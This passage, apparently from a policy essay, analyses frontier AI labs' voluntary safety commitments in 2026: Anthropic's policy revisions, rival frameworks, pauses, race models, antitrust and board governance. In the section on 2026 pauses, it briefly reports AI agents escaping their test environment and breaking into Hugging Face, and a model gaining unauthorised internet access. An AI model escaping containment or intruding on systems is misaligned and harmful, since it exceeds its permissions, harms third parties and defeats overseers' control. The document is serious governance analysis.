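The exceptions in the first row come from an appendix on competitors. A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon match such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant rivals can make that argument and it can't. Restraint was the default under version 2, with an exception for careless rivals, but Anthropic now promises it only if its rivals are careful or well behind.

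The Risk Reports are a real addition, because they cover some unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally and explain why it decided to proceed. Anthropic has also kept some of its softer promises. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company met, almost three months early, a goal that it had set and assessed itself. The goal was to develop an in-house method of finding ways around its weapons classifiers that would match the combined efforts of the outside participants in its reward programme.

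Four further versions followed between April and July 2026, strengthening the policy in some respects and weakening it in others. Version 3.1 stated explicitly that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 let the trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel weapons. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it had redacted a public report, but it also let the company share the full text with as few as 200 people, when previously all staff with regular clearance could read it. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material, but the change leaves fewer employees able to compare what the company knows with what it publishes.

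### The company's reasons and the replies

Anthropic gave up the promise mainly because of competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes in the same passage that "this situation has not yet arisen". It dropped the promise because it expected to be unable to keep it, before any rival had forced it to choose.

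The other reason was that Anthropic hoped companies would be more candid about crossing a threshold if the consequences were less burdensome. A company that must adopt very expensive safeguards or halt work after declaring a threshold crossed has an incentive not to declare it, which may give the public a misleading picture of the risk.

Critics reply that the old policy was valuable because it required a sacrifice. Under that policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have been a visible breach and might have led regulators to step in. If the company had actually paused, it would have shown governments that it thought the danger was serious. Williams and Freund doubt that a report in which the company admits high risk but defends a release would have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own policies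 without copying its new reports.

Some critics also feel misled. The escape clause had always made the promise conditional, but many people took it as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he expected some people to be upset at the move away from "hard commitments", and pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. This is a fair account of the text, but it also means that the promise was weaker than the people relying on it thought.

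Another reply is that if only collective restraint works, as Anthropic says, the company should campaign hard for a law that imposes it. In early 2026, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was doing less than its own argument required. Amodei (2026) has since partly answered this criticism in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines federal legislation that would include control over the pace of development.

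Williams and Freund have mixed views of the change. They first reacted negatively, mostly because Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more favourable after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and then used the escape clause, which would have tempted the company to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Williams and Freund prefer a company that admits what it won't do. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and decides what to redact, and they note that it could easily have promised more, such as a minimum budget for safety work.

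Their argument defends Anthropic's candour well, but it does not support replacing law with commitments. Anthropic, which wrote the first framework, concluded that it could not promise to accept the disadvantage of stopping alone. Its current policy says the industry-wide recommendations would probably be best implemented by having third parties govern all relevant developers, possibly through national regulation.

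### A threshold that moved

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is one test of the claim about honesty. Until February 2026, a model would cross the next research threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk from a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one, at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress.

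Anthropic appears to have moved a safety threshold as it got close to reaching it. But it still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it released the previous model.

The new threshold is also hard to measure. By early 2026, the company's models scored so high on most of the relevant tests that the tests were no longer informative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic therefore based its judgment mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In its August Risk Report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, while agreeing that catastrophic risk from them was low. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators*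 (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report. Because that is so close to two, whether the models count as having crossed the threshold depends on how the company defines the baseline.

On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. This supports its argument about incentives, because the company did not wait for proof from its current models and the declaration no longer commits it to a halt. The declaration does commit it to ambitious security projects, close logging of its internal work and systematic checks on its models' behaviour. Zinner, however, found the declaration in an amended share prospectus and saw no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. American securities law makes companies liable for misleading investors in a prospectus, so that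 law may explain the company's candour as much as the rewritten policy does.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects labs to alter or ignore a threshold when crossing it seems harmless, and to act when a model is obviously dangerous even if it has not technically crossed one. If he is right, the written policy has less influence than the judgment of whoever is in charge at the time.

### Adjustment clauses at OpenAI and Google

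Anthropic's two largest rivals wrote similar provisions into their frameworks in 2025. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards in a risk area if another developer has built or released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm this and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

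The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presents some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, because they protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them. It adds that Google's own adoption of the framework may depend on whether others do the same. Google does not have to confirm that a rival has acted dangerously before adjusting its safeguards, or announce the change.

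OpenAI's clause is the easiest to police because a secret adjustment would break the policy and OpenAI can't act on a forecast of what a rival might do. Anthropic's version 2 clause required only that a rival be close to a threshold. With version 3.0, Anthropic moved nearer to the position Google had taken a year earlier. All three approaches share a weakness, because each company decides for itself whether its rivals' safeguards are good enough, usually without access to the rivals' internal information. A single careless developer could also give several others grounds to relax at once.

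### Pauses in 2026

Despite these clauses, two labs held back valuable models in 2026. In the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was slowing down. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, described a narrower, two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

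OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both the breach and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the company's framework. OpenAI had promised safeguards during development for any such model. It slowed down while the evidence was still preliminary, which is how a framework is supposed to work. But because the breach happened at about the same time, nobody outside the company can tell whether the evidence about Astra would have been enough on its own to prompt the slowdown.

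The next pause followed another containment failure, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* recounts that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Three days before work resumed, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI's frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These rules are useful, but OpenAI adopted them after the failures they might have prevented.

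OpenAI also scrapped a model, Astra 6.1. Scrapping a model is a more expensive form of restraint than pausing it, because the company loses much of what it has spent rather than just delaying the model's income.

These decisions are evidence that companies can show restraint despite competition, but weaker evidence that written commitments produce that restraint. Both pauses came after incidents, when OpenAI faced lawsuits, regulators and worried customers. A company with no framework might have paused for the same reasons. The framework probably did affect what OpenAI looked for, since without a Critical threshold its staff would have had no agreed point at which to slow down because of a model still in training.

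Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work. This delay is harder to explain as a reaction, since *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

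Anthropic's safety policy did not clearly require this delay. The company commits to waiting when it is ahead only if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up, and a lead of a few months hardly meets that condition. In February the company withdrew its promise to pause, but later in the year it held back anyway. Its leaders may have acted out of conviction. They also had reasons to appear careful, since Amodei disclosed the delay less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, in an essay where he asked for legislation. Either way, they were free not to delay, and they will have the same choice with the next model.

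Amodei also announced an experimental rule that would apply even if no incident had occurred. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. He hopes to formalise such steps over time. Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December, two days after his essay, but the page still listed July's version 3.4 as the latest, and that version contains no waiting period.

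## Competition between labs and the cost of holding back alone

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment because it expected to lose ground to rivals that did not pause. An example with two labs shows when this fear would lead a lab to break its promise and what would lead the lab to keep it.

### Two labs and a penalty

Suppose two labs are each about to train a more powerful model. Each can either race or hold back and spend extra months on safety. Each lab's payoff combines its profit with the value it places on avoiding a disaster. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1, because both take more risk and neither gains a lead. If one races while the other holds back, the racer gets 4 and the other gets 0.

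If its rival holds back, a lab gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better by 1 in both cases, so the lab doesn't need to guess what its rival will do. The rival is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both held back. Promising to hold back doesn't change these payoffs, so both labs could make the promise sincerely and still have a reason to break it.

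If a lab expects to lose more than 1 by breaking its promise, racing yields less than 3 against a restrained rival and less than 0 against a racing one, so holding back is better either way. For a fine F and a chance of detection p, the expected cost is pF, which must exceed 1. A regulator who detects one breach in four therefore needs a fine above 4, which is more than everything the racer earns. At that detection rate, a fine of 2 would look severe but have an expected cost of only 0.5.

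The calculation should also include lost reputation and staff departures. If exposure would lose the lab 2 in customers and 1 in researchers who resign, a one-in-four chance of exposure makes the expected loss 0.75. That is just short of the 1 needed to deter a breach, and adding any fine above 1 would be enough. People who think commitments can replace law are in effect claiming that the loss of reputation and staff can be enough without a fine. Staff may matter more than this calculation suggests, because they are more likely than a regulator to learn of a breach.

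The penalty also has to apply to both labs. If only one has promised to hold back, it gets 0 while its rival races and gets 4. The penalty must also grow with the gain from racing. If racing against a restrained rival paid 10 instead of 4, the expected penalty for a breach would have to exceed 7, which at the same detection rate means a fine above 28. A lab's reputation may not become more valuable at the same rate, which is one reason to expect promises to fail when the stakes are highest.

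### When assurance is enough

A small change in the payoffs gives a very different result. Suppose each lab gets 4 if both hold back, and a lab that races while its rival holds back gets only 3, perhaps because an accident at either lab would hurt both, or because customers prefer careful suppliers.

| This lab | Its rival | Payoff to this lab, original example | Payoff to this lab, changed example |
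|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |

The original example is a prisoner's dilemma, and the changed one is an assurance game, or stag hunt. In the changed game, a lab does best by holding back if its rival holds back and by racing if its rival races. No penalty is needed if each lab is confident enough that the other will hold back. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4q and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), so holding back is better whenever q is above one half. If holding back while the rival races were worth −2 instead of 0, a lab would need to be more than 75% sure that its rival would hold back.

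The dispute over voluntary commitments is partly about which of these games the labs are playing. In an assurance game, an outside auditor who can report a breach but not punish it may be enough for labs to keep their commitments. In a prisoner's dilemma, that auditor raises p but leaves F at zero, so nothing changes unless exposure itself harms the lab.

The labs' own statements don't settle which game they are in. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow or temporarily pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" and it could verify this. A lab in an assurance game would mean that, but a lab in a prisoner's dilemma could make the same offer without intending to keep its side, because it would also like its rivals to stop. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic later that year are better evidence. They suggest that holding back alone for a few weeks hurts a leading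 lab less than the example assumes, though they don't show how much a year would hurt it.

Amodei argues that competition can also reward restraint, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits say they joined Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, careful labs gain staff that careless ones lose, which moves the payoffs toward those of an assurance game. His evidence is his own account of his company, and he concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is also real. Benton (2026), who also worked at Anthropic, is more pessimistic, writing in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier lab to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind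 are too severe.

The labs may also face different payoffs. Suppose one has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and the other those of an assurance game. The first will race whatever the other does, and the second, expecting this, will race too. A single reckless lab can therefore lead the others to race even if they would all have preferred restraint. A law that made racing unprofitable for the reckless lab would also reassure the others, and it might do so without anyone paying a fine.

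### What the formal models add

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, generalize the two-lab example in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They assume that the first company to develop a system gains at least a moderate advantage. They also mostly treat companies as caring only about profit, which they don't believe but use as a worst case. Under these assumptions, five things make a company more likely to cooperate: confidence that others will cooperate, a larger gain from joint restraint, a smaller loss from holding back alone, a smaller gain from exploiting someone else's restraint, and a greater shared loss if everyone races.

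Fines are therefore only one remedy. Joint safety research and greater openness also help, by building confidence and reducing what a careful company stands to lose. Repeated dealings help too, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. But if AI advances so fast that one lead decides the contest, there may be no later chance to retaliate. Askell and colleagues note that every change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse is not true. A government unsure which game the labs are playing could therefore prepare for the prisoner's dilemma, which is harder to solve.

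Drug companies also gain from being first, but they don't race to the bottom on safety. "The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" says the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces already make them bear more of the cost of failure. On this account, cooperation among AI companies complements outside pressure but doesn't replace it.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an earlier model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, the result is a disaster that is equally bad for every team.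 The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

For two teams with an enmity of 1, where capability can vary as much as safety, the formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if neither team knows its own or the other's capability. With five teams, the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces their 50% chance to zero, because winning is then no longer worth the extra risk.

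Oddly, more information makes the race more dangerous. If the two fully hostile teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%, because a leader who sees a close competitor cuts precautions to stay ahead. This is a reason for caution about disclosing capabilities, but it doesn't count against safety audits. Auditors who confirmed that a rival was taking precautions, without disclosing how good its next model was, would avoid much of the problem. The percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts, since they are calculated for a race with one winner and one finish line.

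In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) come closest to asking whether promises can work. In their model, developers race in pairs over many rounds. Taking safety precautions costs money and slows a developer down, while skipping them risks a disaster that would wipe out that developer's gains. Over time, developers copy the strategies that earn the most.

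In the paper's main example, a careless developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful one. If the risk of disaster is below about 33%, developers as a group do better by taking the risk. Above about 78%, even a selfish developer chooses safety. Between those levels, developers face a dilemma because all would gain from safety but each prefers to cut corners. Punishing every unsafe developer helps in that range, but when punishment is strong and easy to impose, it also suppresses risk-taking that would have been beneficial, which the paper calls over-regulation.

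Han and colleagues then let developers promise each other to play safe, and punish only those who break that promise. A developer that refuses to promise can take risks without being punished, but developers that are willing to commit mostly respond by taking risks too. With this option, safety becomes more common in the dilemma zone, and risk-taking survives where the risk is low. The results are similar whether the other developer or an outside institution does the punishing.

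The promises in Han and colleagues' model are binding, so the paper offers less support for replacing law with promises than its title suggests. Developers choose whether to commit, and those that cheat are punished. Where punishment is inefficient, developers that promise and then cheat can survive, and Han and colleagues suggest using legal contracts to secure compliance. The 2026 accord has no comparable sanction. The model also counts only the developers' gains and losses, leaving out the people safety law exists to protect, so a 30% risk of disaster can count as worth taking.

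### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

Over the summer of 2026, the heads of the largest labs began to publicly support pacing, which means deliberately slowing or timing frontier AI development across companies. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By late July, after more than 1,200 AI company employees had signed a letter on pacing, Sam Altman of OpenAI had told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

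On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI progress. His rivals responded within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that labs needed to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that other technology executives disagreed, and that some resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

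*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for pacing AI development because AI was speeding up its own development and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face might have done catastrophic damage had they been more capable. It proposes three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to doing on its own. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not ask for a halt to training, and in November he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

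The executives also wanted governments to act. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June Amodei had asked for government power to block dangerous deployments and for mandatory testing for severe risks. Anthropic released a draft legislative proposal on testing alongside Amodei's essay. His November principles for legislation go further and include "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of building its successors. Huamani reports that days before the September essay, OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements.

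A lab can sincerely want a rule that binds every lab and still lose by following it alone, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Similarly, a factory owner can support a pollution law without cutting emissions first. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the calls for a slowdown were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to obtain rules that favour the companies already in the lead. Labs can slow down alone, and both companies did hold back models that autumn, but his test assumes that a sincere lab would accept any loss.

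Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Altman had just said that OpenAI would not list in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Karpf also disputes the September essay's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. He says bank supervisors have an effect because serious government penalties back them. In the two-lab example, Amodei's evaluators would raise p without supplying F.

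### Antitrust and verification

American competition law may forbid the leading labs from agreeing to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they normally condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a coordinated pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

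The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. If each lab decides for itself, there is no agreement and little risk, but also little assurance that the others will pause too. A formal pact gives the most assurance and carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor, who tests every lab's models and triggers the pauses, are easier to defend, although one lab's failed test would still halt another lab's work. The commitments, notices, checks and consequences for cheating that make a pause effective also prove that an agreement exists.

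Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. A society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with frontier AI, because the worst harms would fall on people who never bought anything from the labs. But company lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and triple damages, so labs may never sign even an agreement that a court would uphold.

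The risk became real on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company in a federal court in California. In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) reports that they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance, and it contains no leaked documents. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite these remarks as evidence that the companies knew the risk and went ahead.

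The complaint is only an allegation, and publicly agreeing with an essay is much weaker than signing a contract. Still, the suit makes it harder for labs to reassure each other, even informally. A lab that announces it will slow down if others do is offering the assurance needed to solve a stag hunt, a game in which each player cooperates only if it expects the others to. But a plaintiff can cite the announcement as evidence of that lab's part in a conspiracy.

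Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the labs' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to release better products more slowly could also protect the leading labs' profits, partly at their customers' expense. Felstead, who wants a narrow mechanism for safety agreements, also opposes any general exemption. Congress could remove the antitrust problem by requiring developers to stop at defined thresholds, since obeying a statute isn't a conspiracy. But the labs' restraint would then depend on a law, which voluntary commitments were supposed to make unnecessary.

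Even with legal permission, each lab would have to know that the others had slowed down. Customers can see whether a company has released a model, but not whether it is training one or using an unreleased model to speed up its own research. Benton warns that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. The parties would also have to define slowing down and agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Uncertainty about any of this lowers q in an assurance game and p in a prisoner's dilemma, so verification matters in both. The law could help by giving inspectors a right of entry that a lab could not withdraw.

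### Rivals abroad

A national law also has a competition problem, because it doesn't control what foreign developers build. Sacks objected in August 2026 that an AI regulator would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). In 2019, Askell and colleagues raised the related worry that countries might compete to offer the lightest rules, because AI companies can relocate fairly easily.

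Amodei accepts part of the objection. In September he wrote that American labs can slow down only by as much as they lead China's, or Chinese projects would pull ahead. If the lead were six months, a law could require every American lab to spend three more months on safety without changing the order among them or letting a Chinese lab overtake them. But if the law added three months to every generation of models and Chinese labs kept their pace, the second delay would use up the lead.

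This limits what a national law can do, but it doesn't justify relying on voluntary commitments, because a promise by American companies binds Chinese ones even less. A law would at least hold competing American labs to the same rules. It can also set conditions for any foreign company that wants to sell in the country, though not for what the company develops at home or gives away as open weights (models anyone can download and run).

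A longer slowdown would need China's participation, and an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai interpreted Anthropic's June proposal as implying the same. Amodei wants Washington to pursue cooperation with Beijing on safety while keeping its export controls, and he has welcomed a hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. Labs can lobby for such measures, but only governments can conclude a treaty or control exports.

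## Boards and outside evaluators as enforcers

A lab that can rewrite its safety framework at will could still constrain itself by giving outsiders power over its board, or by letting them watch its work and publish what they find. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried both. The value of either approach depends on what the outsiders can do when the company breaks a promise.

### Who can sue and who can dismiss

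Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must seek long-term value for its stockholders, and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. Anthropic and OpenAI are instead public benefit corporations, which are also for-profit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires their directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to go public, gives that benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's lasting good.

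The public benefit corporation is most useful to directors who want to be careful. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors could hardly have refused Elon Musk's high offer even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price. In July 2026, a Delaware court confirmed this freedom in a case about the student lender MPower Financing, holding that such directors don't have to pursue the highest price above all else when control of the company changes hands (Greco and Guarnera, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, 2026).

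The same freedom protects directors who put profit first. If Anthropic's board approved a release that broke the company's safety policy, anyone the model injured could sue the company for negligence. But members of the public could not sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit, because the directors owe them no such duty. Only stockholders can enforce the duty to balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

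Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 therefore made a suit much easier to bring. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports an offer price of $83 a share and an opening price that briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. At that valuation, 2% of the company would have cost over $40 billion. At the offer price, about 24,100 shares now meet the threshold, and some employees presumably own that many.

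Winning would still be hard. The court must side with directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved their decision. The MPower stockholders challenged a deal that let two lenders raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. The court dismissed their claims because they conceded that the directors who approved the deal were independent and attacked only the search for better offers. Damages are also unlikely. Delaware lets companies shield directors from damages except in cases such as disloyalty or bad faith. If directors have no conflict of interest, a failure to balance counts as neither unless the charter provides otherwise.

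Stockholders may also struggle to learn that anything is wrong. A public benefit corporation must report to them on its mission at least every two years, but its board chooses the objectives and the measures of success. The corporation doesn't have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

A company can go further and put another body above its board:

| Structure | Who can dismiss directors | Who can sue over the mission |
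|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation alone | Stockholders | Stockholders with 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed |
| The same, controlled by a nonprofit | The nonprofit's board | The same stockholders, and a state attorney general can sue the nonprofit |
| The same, with a trust that elects directors | The trustees, for the directors they elect | The same stockholders, and whoever the trust agreement allows to sue the trustees |

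### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust owns a single "Class T" share, which carries no right to profits but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors. If the company broke a safety promise, the trustees could replace those directors, and the new majority could dismiss the chief executive. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so neither management nor investors can simply vote them out.

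In October 2026, four of the five trustee seats were filled: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A similar comment could be made about the board's safety and risk committee, whose members KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists as the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official. Experienced people can hire technical advisers, but they have to recognise when they need advice.

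The trust has also not always had the board majority it is entitled to. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted seven board seats in early October, four of which the trust fills. One of those four had been empty since a director resigned in May, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, including Dario Amodei, who could break a tie as chief executive. For about five months, the trust could have secured its majority by filling the seat but hadn't.

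Outsiders knew little about the rules that bind the trustees, because the trust agreement was still unpublished when loops wrote. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), Bilanz's German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, described the trust as able to block major decisions under undisclosed terms. In the company's charter, loops found a weaker right, to advance notice of certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Anthropic has said that the agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of large, long-standing stockholders, whose interests the trust is supposed to check.

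The listing added a second centre of control. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds one "Class F" share, with 50.1% of the vote on most matters put to stockholders, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the share follows the split among public stockholders if a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote. It disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

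Public stockholders cannot outvote the founders, however many shares they buy, so an investor who thinks Anthropic spends too much or too little on safety can do little except sell or sue. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the filing also denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if they have the support of employees, who have their own class of shares with votes on a few matters.

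Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq counts Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the requirement for an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

So far the structure has protected the company's freedom to pursue its mission better than it has protected any particular promise. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, its procedure required the board to approve the change after consulting the trust, but this did not prevent the change. The trustees may have agreed with it, and a trustee could honestly think that a lab serves humanity better by staying at the frontier than by stopping. But "responsible development" is compatible with either choice, so people who relied on the pause commitment had no claim under the charter.

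### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later put its business into a subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. A charity's assets must serve its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general can go to court to enforce this. So when OpenAI wanted to restructure to let investors hold ordinary shares, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, not to object.

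OpenAI's restructuring took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with a stake of about 26% in a new public benefit corporation. The foundation alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them at any time. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set out her conditions in a statement of no objection, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed to similar terms in a memorandum of understanding.

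The attorneys general's most unusual condition is that OpenAI's directors, when deciding questions of safety and security, may consider only the company's mission and not stockholders' returns. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, must weigh mission and returns against each other. The OpenAI Foundation also keeps a safety and security committee that can order precautions, up to halting the release of a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, attends the company's board meetings but is not allowed to sit on the board. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

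The OpenAI foundation's authority over the company is formally the strongest internal check at any frontier lab, but when the restructuring took effect, nearly all of the foundation's directors, including Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. To punish that board for a reckless release, most of them would have had to dismiss themselves. Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation also has money at stake. Its shares, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, pay for its charitable work, so a long halt could cost it a great deal. The legal power to dismiss an executive may also be unusable in practice. The nonprofit's board removed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

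The attorneys general have better reason to act, since voters elect them and they own no shares. But they could impose the conditions only because OpenAI had started as a charity and needed their consent to restructure. Anthropic has never been a charity, and Google and Meta are ordinary companies, so no state official had the same power over them. OpenAI's strictest commitment therefore gets its force from charity law, which makes it poor evidence that a company can bind itself without the law.

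### Evaluators inside the labs

Directors get much of their information from the managers they supervise, which limits what they can act on. Outside evaluators could give directors and the public another source of information.

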